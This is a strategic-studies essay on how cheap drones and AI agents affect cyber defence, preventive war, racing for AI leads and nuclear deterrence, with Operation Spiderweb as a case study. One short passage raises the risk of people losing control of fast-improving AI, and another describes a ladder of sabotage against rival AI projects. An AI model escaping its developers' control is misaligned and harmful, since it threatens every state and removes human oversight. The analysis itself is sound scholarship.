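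Ordinary repairs have sped up as well. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October. Defenders seemed to be winning in September, when software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, officials had seen such a rise. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers had increasingly used AI since September, often with cheap open-weight models, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

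That detail exposes a gap in the zero-day model, which assumes that every flaw the defender finds gets fixed everywhere. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar point about organisations that are slow to invest in security: the later, defensive part of the curve arrives only if defenders really do spend the money. The model can include this with one more number. Let *u* be the share of known flaws that an organisation actually fixes on its own machines. If both sides find *x* of the *N* flaws, the attacker can use:

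usable flaws = *x* × (1 − *ux*/*N*)

For an organisation that fixes everything, the number peaks at 25 out of 100 and then falls to zero, as before. For one that fixes only half, it rises from 37.5 when each side has found 50 flaws to 50 when each has found all 100. When *u* is one half or less, the number never starts to fall, so better tools keep helping the attacker.

Software's position on the curve therefore varies by organisation. A large technology company that uses the best models and installs fixes within days may be past the peak, while a hospital or a town council with old machines may never reach it. Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, which would leave even some competent organisations behind.

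Software as a whole is probably still on the part of the curve where growth helps attackers. The number of fixes has been breaking records, whereas extra searching would turn up fewer flaws if defenders were close to finding them all. This evidence is not conclusive, because better tools also uncover kinds of flaws that nobody could find before. Even past the peak, defenders would not be safe for some time, because an attacker who needs only one flaw to get in is not much worse off with 9 zero days than with 25.

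Defenders have one advantage that the model leaves out: time. Open-weight models trail the leading ones in hacking by several months, so a developer that gives defenders its new model first lets them search for vulnerabilities before most attackers can. Whether those months are enough depends mainly on how quickly machine owners install the fixes.

### The costly middle

Bressler and colleagues argue that the relationship between attack's advantage and states' welfare is U-shaped, so a shift towards defence can sometimes leave states worse off. In their model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a little spending is enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to deter each other, and if war comes anyway it is long and destructive.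 When attack has an overwhelming advantage, war is likely but tends to be short.

Military spending is high when neither attacking nor defending has a built-in advantage, partly because extra arms are most useful then. The larger army is more likely to decide the war, so both sides keep adding to theirs. If whoever attacks first will almost certainly win, or almost certainly lose, a somewhat larger army makes little difference.

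Heavy spending can also make war itself more attractive, because the winner no longer has to pay for it. Suppose each state has an income of 1 a year and spends *a* of it on arms. The issues in dispute are worth *v* a year, the war costs the winner *c* a year afterwards, ruling the loser is worth *k* a year, and *d* is the value of next year's income relative to this year's. Rearranging the condition for peace in the simplest version of the model gives the chance of victory above which an attack pays:

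break-even chance = [*d*(1 − *a*) + *v*/2] ÷ [*v* − *c* + *d*(1 + *k*)]

Suppose *d* is 0.9, *v* is 0.2, *c* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.5. If both states spend 10 percent of their income on arms, an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 73 percent. If they spend 30 percent, the threshold falls to 58 percent. If war is costly enough, even certain victory is not worthwhile, so the balance between attack and defence no longer matters. In this example, with arms spending at 10 percent, that happens when *c* exceeds 0.64. Bressler and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons could have this effect if both sides can retaliate.

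The claim that overwhelming offensive advantage is better than a moderate one depends on the winner absorbing the loser and ending the rivalry for good, as happened when Japan's warring states became one country around 1600. Even then, the loser gets nothing. Bressler and colleagues themselves urge caution, because leaders who expected a quick victory have so often been wrong.

The costly middle is the more relevant part of the model for cheap mass. Ukraine is already in a similar position, spending a huge share of its economy on a war that neither side can finish. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right about scaling, other rivals could end up there too, even if they start out safer. Two states that can now defend themselves easily might both buy large numbers of drones or AI agents, which would at first make attack easier. They would then have to spend much more to deter each other, until one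 of them could afford to cover the gaps in its defences.

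## Does a short lead make racing or striking first more tempting?

Quick copying makes being first less valuable, because the leader's advantage doesn't last as long. It also puts pressure on a leader that means to use the advantage to act sooner. In most cases the loss of value probably matters more than the pressure to hurry, except when the leader can quickly do something whose results will last after its rivals catch up.

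A short lead can make a state less willing to race for a weapon but quicker to use it. Suppose a new weapon costs $10 billion to develop and is worth $1 billion a month to the only state that has it. The lead is worth $60 billion if rivals need five years to copy the weapon, but only $6 billion if they need six months, in which case the state would do better to let somebody else go first. Now suppose the state already has the weapon and wants it for a campaign that will take five months. A five-year lead lets it negotiate for more than four and a half years, and a six-month lead for only one month, before it has to decide whether to attack.

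A short lead also gives the follower less reason to attack the leader's factories or data centres. Being six months behind is less frightening than being five years behind, and the follower can wait and copy.

### Why a fading lead can lead to war

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, and a preemptive war because it thinks the enemy is about to attack. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), written for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, observes that the distinction blurs in practice, because a cautious leader may treat a rival's growth as an attack already under way.

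Either kind of war is a puzzle if leaders are rational. War destroys things both sides value, so there should always be a settlement both would prefer to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives two reasons why they may not reach it. States bluff about their strength and resolve, so they can misjudge each other. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a good deal exists but one side will have a reason to break it later, and no world government can enforce it.

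A small example shows how a commitment problem causes preventive war. A leader and a follower divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. In each period the follower makes an offer, and the leader accepts it or fights. Whoever wins a war takes everything in that period and any later one. War lowers the leader's payoff by 0.1 a period, and both sides care about the future as much as the present.

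Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 0.9 now but will be 0.4 in the second period, once the follower has copied its weapons. If the leader fights now, it expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in each period, or 1.6 in total. If it waits, the follower will offer it only 0.3 in the second period, because that is all the leader could then get by fighting. Even if the follower offers everything in the first period, which is worth 1, the leader gets only 1.3 in total from peace, so it attacks.

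Both sides could have done better than war. If the follower kept a promise to give the leader 0.85 in each of the two periods, the leader would get 1.7 in total and the follower would get 0.3. The follower can expect only 0.2 from war, before subtracting its losses. But by the second period the follower would be strong enough to break the promise, and both sides know that at the start.

If the leader's chance of winning will fall only from 0.7 to 0.4, fighting now yields 1.2. The follower can still offer up to 1.3, so peace holds. In general, if the leader's chance falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂ and war costs it *c* a period, it attacks when:

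*p*₁ − *p*₂ > 1 − (*p*₁ − *c*)

The left side is what the leader loses in the second period by waiting. The right side is the most the follower can offer the leader in the first period beyond what the leader would get by fighting. In the first case, the leader loses 0.5 by waiting, and the follower can offer at most 0.2 extra. In the second, the leader loses 0.3, and the follower can offer up to 0.4 extra.

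The leader in this example fears the peace it will have to accept after the follower has grown stronger, rather than an attack by the follower. Fearon attributes this fear to declining states and illustrates it with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on oil.

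*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a more general condition: bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus left after each side gets what it could win by fighting. The speed of a shift therefore matters as well as its size. In a three-period version of the example, if the leader's chance of winning drops from 0.7 to 0.4 in the second period and stays there, fighting at the start yields 1.8 and the best peaceful offer is 1.6, so the leader attacks. If the chance drops to 0.55 in the second period and to 0.4 only in the third, the leader could still demand 0.9 for the last two periods together. Peace can then yield 1.9, so the leader does not attack.

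A fast shift in power is dangerous only if one side has a large advantage to lose. Quick copying makes power shift quickly, which is a reason to think cheap mass is dangerous, but no drone has yet given either side in Ukraine anything close to a 90% chance of winning the war.

### When the war outlasts the lead

The example also assumes that the war ends before the follower catches up. If it does not, the leader fights part of the war at worse odds. Suppose the leader fights a share *s* of the war with a 0.9 chance of winning and the rest with a 0.4 chance, and that its overall chance is the weighted average, 0.9*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*). If half the war comes after the lead has gone, the overall chance is 0.65 and fighting yields only 1.1. War is worth starting only if the leader expects to do more than 70 percent of the fighting while it is still ahead (*s* > 0.7).

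| Leader's chance of winning, now and later | Kind of war | Value of fighting now | Best peaceful offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, then 0.4 | Quick, with lasting results | 1.6 | 1.3 | War |
| 0.7, then 0.4 | Quick, with lasting results | 1.2 | 1.3 | Peace |
| 0.9, then 0.4 | Half fought after the lead has gone | 1.1 | 1.3 | Peace |
| 0.9, then 0.4 | Quick, but the results last one period | 1.1 | 1.3 | Peace |

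In the last row, the leader gets 0.8 from its victory in the first period. By the second period, the follower has recovered and offers 0.3, the same as it would have offered without a war.

Drone leads have mostly ended before the wars in which armies used them. Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones lasted about as long as the Kursk campaign, but the war has gone on for nearly five years. A general who expected a new drone to stay ahead for six months would have a good reason to attack sooner in a war already under way, but not to start a large one. Some cyberattacks take only hours, so an attacker could finish one well within an AI lead of three months.

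A surprise attack can be tempting even if nobody expects the balance of power to change. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, each loses 0.1 by fighting, win or lose, and each has a 55 percent chance of winning if it attacks first. Attacking first is then worth 0.55 minus 0.1, so each state will keep the peace if it gets at least 0.45, and any split from 45:55 to 55:45 is safe. If attacking first raises the chance of winning to 65 percent, each needs at least 0.55, and no split can give both states that much.

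Salvos of cheap missiles and drones could create a first-strike advantage where a few costly targets are exposed. But Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes war by itself. The European powers of 1914 saw a large advantage in striking first, yet they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. More plausibly, a first-strike advantage leaves fewer deals that both sides would keep, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

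Fearon is also careful about how much preventive motives explain. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army, which made them readier to risk a general war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. A rising state may also be better off giving up some of its new strength, or letting its rival make an equal gain, if that prevents an attack.

*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, summarises a more fundamental objection from the political scientists Debs and Monteiro. If the leader can see the follower building up its forces, it can threaten to attack before they are ready, and a follower that believes the threat won't start building. On this view, a build-up leads to preventive war only if the leader is unsure whether it is happening, which is why states keep such programmes secret or ambiguous.

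That argument is less reassuring about cheap mass than about nuclear weapons. A state that downloads an open-weight model or converts a few workshops to drone production leaves much less for satellites to detect than one that builds a reactor. The leader would also find it hard to threaten credibly over such a small step. Mass production is easier to see and, as the war in Ukraine has shown, takes longer.

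### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew the monopoly would not last. In January 1947 Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the US Army's director of plans, told an audience at the National War College that the Soviet Union would have the bomb within a few years. When a large advantage is temporary, as this one was, the model predicts a preventive war if the war can be quick.

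Several prominent people did propose a preventive war. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war, though he later denied it for a time. Many commentators say he wanted to force the Soviet Union into a world government before it had the bomb. The Office of Net Assessment's report attributes similar reasoning to Winston Churchill.

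American officers discussed the idea more guardedly, because it went against the belief that their country never strikes first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a classified memo in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought mainly with atomic weapons. In a 1947 report, the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll wrote that the United States must be ready to attack before an enemy could do it serious harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to President Truman with the paragraphs on this point marked for special attention.

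The two most public appeals for preventive war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended but while the Soviet arsenal was still new. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the country should pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon after, General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief of staff relieved him of his post. Anderson had long taught that bombers would mostly get through, so the only defence was to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off.

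Truman rejected the idea outright, writing later that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." The Office of Net Assessment's report gives moral aversion to starting a war as the most important reason the United States did not use its monopoly. It also mentions the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was far less reckless than Hitler had been. If Kennan was right, the peace Washington would have to accept later was tolerable, and it had less to gain by fighting while it had the monopoly.

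There were military reasons too. According to Gentile, early plans for a war with the Soviet Union began with an atomic air offensive but also prepared for an invasion. The Harmon Report, a 1949 study, concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without breaking the population's will to fight, and might strengthen it. Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. *Sword and Shield*, a lecture on the early Cold War, puts Soviet forces at a little over 3 million in 1947, against about 1.5 million for the United States.

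In terms of the example, the American chance of a quick victory was well below 0.9, and the war might have outlasted the monopoly. American restraint therefore fits the model, but Truman may have held back because he thought starting such a war was wrong, and a single case can't separate the two explanations. The case does rule out the simplest version of the theory, in which a state about to lose its monopoly on a supreme weapon always attacks.

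The four-year nuclear monopoly also did not allow the United States to dictate a lasting political settlement, partly because the Soviet Union had a large advantage in soldiers. The Soviet Union did not join a world government or give up its bomb programme.

### Could a lead of months in AI be decisive?

Some people think even a short lead in AI could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to lastingly impose its will on all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if AI takes over the work of improving AI, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because in that time one side might go from roughly human-level systems to far superhuman ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes this alongside similar claims. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written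 that a temporary lead could become a durable one. A pitch to Anthropic's investors said that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

That prediction has not come true so far. In late 2026 open-weight developers were still matching the leaders' public models after about three to seven months. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) illustrate the mechanism behind the prediction by imagining one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if bottlenecks held the overall gain to a factor of ten, a decade of progress would take a year. A leader that reached this point three months before its rival would make what used to be thirty months of progress before the rival got there.

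Amadori and colleagues also report the belief that the gap could then only grow, but that does not follow from faster research alone. If the follower reaches the same point three months later and goes through the same stages at the same speed, it stays three months behind, even if the gap in capability widens for a while. For the lead to become permanent, the leader has to stop the follower, or the follower has to lack the chips to keep up that speed. A chip shortage is quite possible, since Anthropic has a tenfold advantage over two Chinese developers in spending on computing power, and Epoch AI says OpenAI's advantage is larger.

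Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether a slight lead would bring any advantage. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of thinking. They accept that a very advanced AI might let its owner dominate a rival who had only today's systems, but it may not let them dominate a rival one step behind. Dominance might require AI at, say, capability level 30 when everyone else is at level 15. Drawing on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, they describe a view in which military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the weapons that matter, such as drones. Robotics has advanced slowly, so the owner of a better model may not be able to make more weapons for some time.

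They add that a state may not be able to get far ahead, because rivals can steal a model's weights. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a determined attempt by a well-resourced state.

A defender of Aschenbrenner could answer that some uses of AI do not depend on having many weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest one example, a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. A rival with a million drones might struggle to replace or supply them if its power grid and factories stopped working. Stolen weights would also be less useful to a rival with few chips. Large numbers of weapons therefore seem to protect a follower well against invasion but much less against sabotage.

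Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage even harder to achieve. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that one is possible, because its holder would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a less than disastrous level, which would require several difficult technical achievements at once.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also respond to those who expect runaway progress. They argue that the faster AI improves, the more likely people are to lose control of it, in which case no state has the advantage. This is a sound reason for the leader to slow down, but it would not reassure the leader's rivals, because an AI that escapes the leader's control threatens them as much as one the leader controls.

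### Would rivals wait to find out?

If an AI lead is likely to grow instead of fade, the follower is the declining power, so it has the motive for preventive war. Hendrycks and colleagues think this motive already restrains everybody. They expect rivals to sabotage the project of any state that bids for dominance through AI, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

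They describe a ladder of possible attacks that starts with spying and moves up to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data, and then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes come near the top, though they think these would probably be unnecessary. Hiding a data centre would not help much, because burying it could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and insiders and hackers could still get in. They cite precedents for considering such attacks, including American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Sabotaging one project is more tempting than fighting a war because it costs much less.

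Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see two problems with the standoff. Sabotage could delay progress but not stop it, because chips and methods keep improving everywhere and bombing can't prevent that. And if projects become good at resisting hackers and spies, missiles are the only threat left, so a government might fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous model there. Every government involved would also have to understand the arrangement before a crisis began. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff needs upkeep and do not expect it to last for decades. They recommend placing data centres far from cities, agreeing on what counts as a dangerous project, and allowing inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying.

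The argument also depends on the follower believing that it cannot catch up by other means. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. Rivals will keep pace by stealing the project's results if their spies can get in, and may attack it if they can't. A project that leaks is therefore safer from attack than one with perfect security, which is a good reason to think that quick copying calms a rivalry.

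Katzke and Futerman argue mainly that the case for racing is self-defeating. A state has a strong reason to race only if the winner would gain an overwhelming military advantage, but then rivals have an equally strong reason to attack before it wins. If the gains are gradual, rivals can keep up and there is little to win. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0.

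Restraint requires more trust when winning alone is worth more. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. With these payoffs, restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better if *q* is more than one-ninth. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, *q* would have to be more than half. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each side would race whatever it expected the other to do.

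Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum overstate how far their payoffs favour restraint. In their final version of the game without outside enforcement, a state gets 3 if neither races or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is then never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which they say is all that matters. Their case against racing therefore rests mostly on the remedies they propose, which are deterrence and agreements that outsiders can verify and enforce.

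Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a state could choose to race despite knowing the risk. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. States race for this reason when they distrust each other, as governments do most of the time. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that talk of an unavoidable race increases that distrust and so helps to cause the race.

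A leader might try to reduce the danger by promising not to abuse its position. Patell and Guest explain that this is hard because the gains from breaking the promise could be larger than any penalty people can now imagine, and a different government may be in power when the promise has to be kept. They still think restraint could help, because rivals need only enough reassurance to make war look like the worse option. A short lead makes the promise easier to believe, because rivals who expect to catch up within a year have to trust the leader only until then.

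### Making a brief lead last

A brief lead is therefore most dangerous when its holder can use it to gain something lasting, such as territory that is hard to take back. Turkish TB2 drones helped Azerbaijan win its 2020 war, and Azerbaijan has kept the territory it gained even though drones have since become far more common on all sides. Cheap mass may make such gains easier to keep, since it now favours whoever already holds the ground. A state with a few months' advantage in attack could seize a border district and then defend it with ordinary drones.

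Aschenbrenner hopes for a gentler version, in which the United States waits until it is clearly going to win and then offers China a deal. China would accept limits on its own AI in exchange for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. Fearon's commitment problem applies fully here, because China would have only an American promise to rely on if the American lead is permanent, and could sign now and renegotiate after catching up if the lead is temporary.

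The leader can also lengthen its lead by holding the follower back. It can do this without violence by restricting chips and blocking distillation, or more quickly with a cyberattack on the follower's data centres. But the slower measures give the follower time to respond, and may frighten it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It argues that the risk of war is significant, mainly because neither side could bind itself to a settlement.

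Faster AI research would be the most powerful way to make a lead last, but the evidence that research has begun to speed up is mixed. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, though its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

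METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a very different result a month later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). It used figures OpenAI had published on how well its models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. The prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If research as a whole had sped up that much, a three-month lead would equal 21 months of progress at the old rate.

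The two findings can both be true because they come from different companies and measure different things. Prediction error on one company's code is a narrow measure, and a faster fall does not by itself show that AI caused it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives more direct evidence about what AI contributes. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code for serving models to users. An organisation in that position still needs its researchers, but they can get much more done.

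Google DeepMind's account has also shifted. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved in the same direction that month. Everyone who worked on its update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

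If one company is accelerating and others are not, leads between companies could grow quickly, and a rival government would have more reason to worry than it did a year ago. The lag of open-weight models will be an imperfect sign of this, because the American chip restrictions of November 2026 would also increase that lag.

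## Can cheap mass weaken nuclear deterrence?

Cheap drones can destroy nuclear bombers on the ground and damage the radars that warn of an attack. They can't find a missile submarine at sea, and most are too slow to catch a road-mobile missile launcher. Large nuclear powers rely mainly on submarines and missiles for retaliation, so cheap mass has so far done little to weaken their second-strike capability. It could still make a crisis more dangerous if leaders doubt that their nuclear forces would survive, or if they mistake an attack on conventional weapons for an attack on nuclear ones.

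### What cheap drones can reach

Strategists used to assume that only nuclear weapons could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. That helped stability, because anyone who tried would be starting a nuclear war. Trinkunas and Lin worry that newer weapons are removing this barrier. An attacker who used only conventional weapons might expect the victim to hesitate before answering with nuclear ones, even after losing much of its nuclear force.

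How realistic such an attack is depends on the target.

| Target | Can cheap drones destroy it? | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers parked in the open | Yes | A launch point within range |
| Early-warning radars | Often | Enough drones to get past the defences |
| Submarines in port | They might damage one | A heavier warhead |
| Missiles in silos | No | Powerful, very accurate missiles |
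| Mobile launchers in the field | Rarely | Constant tracking and fast missiles |
| Submarines at sea | No | Undersea sensors, aircraft and attack submarines |

Bombers and radars are the easiest targets because they are fragile and their locations are well known. A nuclear state that lost an early-warning radar like the one Iran knocked out in Qatar could still retaliate, but it would have less warning of the next attack.

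Mobile launchers are much harder to hit. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) explains why some analysts think this is changing. Drones could watch the areas where launchers drive, and software could combine their images with other intelligence almost immediately. But the attacker would have to track launchers across a large country at once, pass their positions to its weapons, and hit them before they moved.

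Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, and the nearest attack drone is 540 kilometres away and flies at 180 kilometres an hour. The drone needs three hours to get there. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 120 kilometres of its starting point, an area of about 45,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Estonia. If a missile arrives in ten minutes, the launcher has gone less than 7 kilometres, and the area is about 140 square kilometres. Roads would narrow the search in both cases. A surveillance drone overhead could also send updates if it survived and kept its radio link.

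The attacker also has to destroy nearly all the launchers. If a country has 50 and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, five survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about half a percent. Five nuclear missiles are enough to destroy several cities. This calculation treats each miss as independent. If all the tracking depended on one network, the defender might fool it and save many launchers at once.

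The best evidence that hunting missile launchers is getting easier comes from Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Israel combined intelligence, covert methods and conventional forces to greatly reduce Iran's ability to fire ballistic missiles in return. Israel needed far more than cheap drones to do this, and Iran was firing missiles at its neighbours again within nine months. CSIS thinks China has particular reason to worry because it has concentrated on building missile silos, which cannot move, so its forces are more vulnerable to a disarming attack than you would expect from their numbers.

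Submarines at sea are the safest nuclear forces. Sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, might detect a submarine as it passed. Horowitz doubts that such sensors would make submarines detectable throughout the oceans. Underwater drones carry little power and have trouble communicating, and an attacker would need a very large number of sensors with better batteries and smaller electronics. He accepts that the risk would grow if these technologies advanced faster than most experts expect.

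AI agents, the other kind of cheap mass, might threaten the networks that carry launch orders. Trinkunas and Lin say hackers could in principle cut nuclear forces off from their leaders or corrupt the information they receive. They suggest keeping the old hard-wired systems with human operators, which worked well throughout the Cold War and give hackers less to attack.

### Operation Spiderweb

The clearest case of cheap drones hitting nuclear forces is Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia with small drones that its agents had hidden in cargo trucks nearby. Operators launched the drones remotely over Russia's mobile phone network. According to Stratfor, the attack used 117 quadcopters costing $600 to $1,000 each, or at most $117,000 in total. By comparison, one Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $1.4 million.

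The drones were the cheap part of Operation Spiderweb. Ukraine spent eighteen months preparing the attack, according to Liang (2025) in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*. At 2026 production rates, Ukrainian factories make 117 small drones in seven or eight minutes, but few countries could smuggle them thousands of kilometres into enemy territory. The operation therefore depended much more on secrecy and access than on numbers.

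Estimates of the damage vary widely, partly because some count only destroyed aircraft while others include damaged ones. Ukraine's security service claimed 41 aircraft. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed aircraft and drone footage showed up to 23. American officials thought the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed 10 or 11, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*. Liang counts 12: seven Tu-95MS long-range bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3s and a cargo plane. The lower figures for destroyed aircraft are probably closer to the truth. Even President Zelensky spoke of about a dozen that would take years to restore.

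Losing seven Tu-95MS bombers mattered more for Russia's conventional war than for its nuclear deterrent. Russia had an estimated 52 of them, so it lost about 13 percent. Starchak (2025) notes in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* that Russia makes only one strategic bomber a year and would need at least seven years to replace the seven. But they made up just 1 percent of Russia's roughly 700 long-range missiles and bombers for delivering strategic nuclear weapons.

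In *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* (Missile Matters), the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann doubts that Russia expects its bombers to survive a full-scale nuclear war. The bombers are parked close together, take a long time to launch and may need hours to reach their targets. Russia relies on submarines and road-mobile missiles for retaliation.

The bombers were also more exposed than they had to be. Starchak writes that Russian planners still assumed nobody would attack them, because an attack might provoke a nuclear response. Ukraine had already hit the bomber base at Engels in 2022, and Russia later moved some aircraft elsewhere, but it had only four airfields suitable for permanent basing. It had built no shelters, although the New START arms treaty allowed hangars that did not obstruct monitoring. The defence minister publicly promised shelters in July 2024, but officials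 first showed him a model only a few days before Spiderweb. The design was a half-open fabric hangar that would not have stopped a drone.

Ukraine has kept attacking the fleet. *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia’s Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reported two more losses in six weeks in 2026. By November, Russia had gathered 47 strategic bombers at the Ukrainka base in the Far East, beyond the reach of most drones flying from Ukraine, according to 15min's *Rusija pirmą kartą į Tolimuosius Rytus perkėlė visus strateginius bombonešius*. But Hoffmann lists Ukrainka among Spiderweb's original targets, so distance alone may not protect the bombers from drones launched from a truck. With so many bombers at one base, a successful attack there could now destroy much more of the fleet.

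### Did nuclear deterrence fail?

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, argues in *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that Spiderweb is part of a wider failure of nuclear deterrence. Moscow had said in 2024 that an attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Ukraine attacked anyway, and Russia replied by firing 400 drones and 40 missiles at Kyiv, without making new nuclear threats. Gottemoeller's other examples include Iran's attacks on Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. In March 2026 Iran aimed at the Dimona reactor, which produces Israel's plutonium.

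Starchak, by contrast, sees Russia's strategic bombers as an ordinary target. Russia had used them for years to fire conventional missiles, first at Syria and then at Ukraine, so in practice they had become conventional weapons. He thinks Russia's nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States and at preventing a global war, which Spiderweb did not risk starting.

Starchak's reading fits the history better. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, so nuclear weapons have never reliably prevented conventional attacks by states without them. Gottemoeller agrees that nuclear weapons still restrain Russia and NATO, which have avoided fighting each other directly. Spiderweb instead discredited Russia's more ambitious threat to use nuclear weapons over a limited loss. Gottemoeller warns that leaders who make such threats either make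 their nuclear force less credible by not carrying them out or face unbearable pressure to do so.

Attacks on nuclear forces are still risky. Russia tolerated losing 1 percent of its delivery systems, but that is weak evidence of how it would respond to losing 20 percent. Hoffmann thinks destroying a missile submarine in port would be far more dangerous than hitting bombers, because each submarine matters so much for retaliation. Starchak names docked submarines among the possible next targets, since their locations are also known. He also asks how Russia would identify an attacker who didn't claim responsibility. Ukraine did claim responsibility, but in a crisis between nuclear powers, a government could blame the wrong enemy for drones launched from an unmarked truck.

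### Fear and haste in a crisis

Trinkunas and Lin describe several ways new weapons could make leaders act too soon. If a government thinks an enemy could disable its nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons, it has a reason to strike first. It might also adopt launch on warning, which means firing before an incoming attack has landed, or let commanders in the field launch without an order from the top. Both measures make a nuclear force harder to disarm but also make an accidental war more likely.

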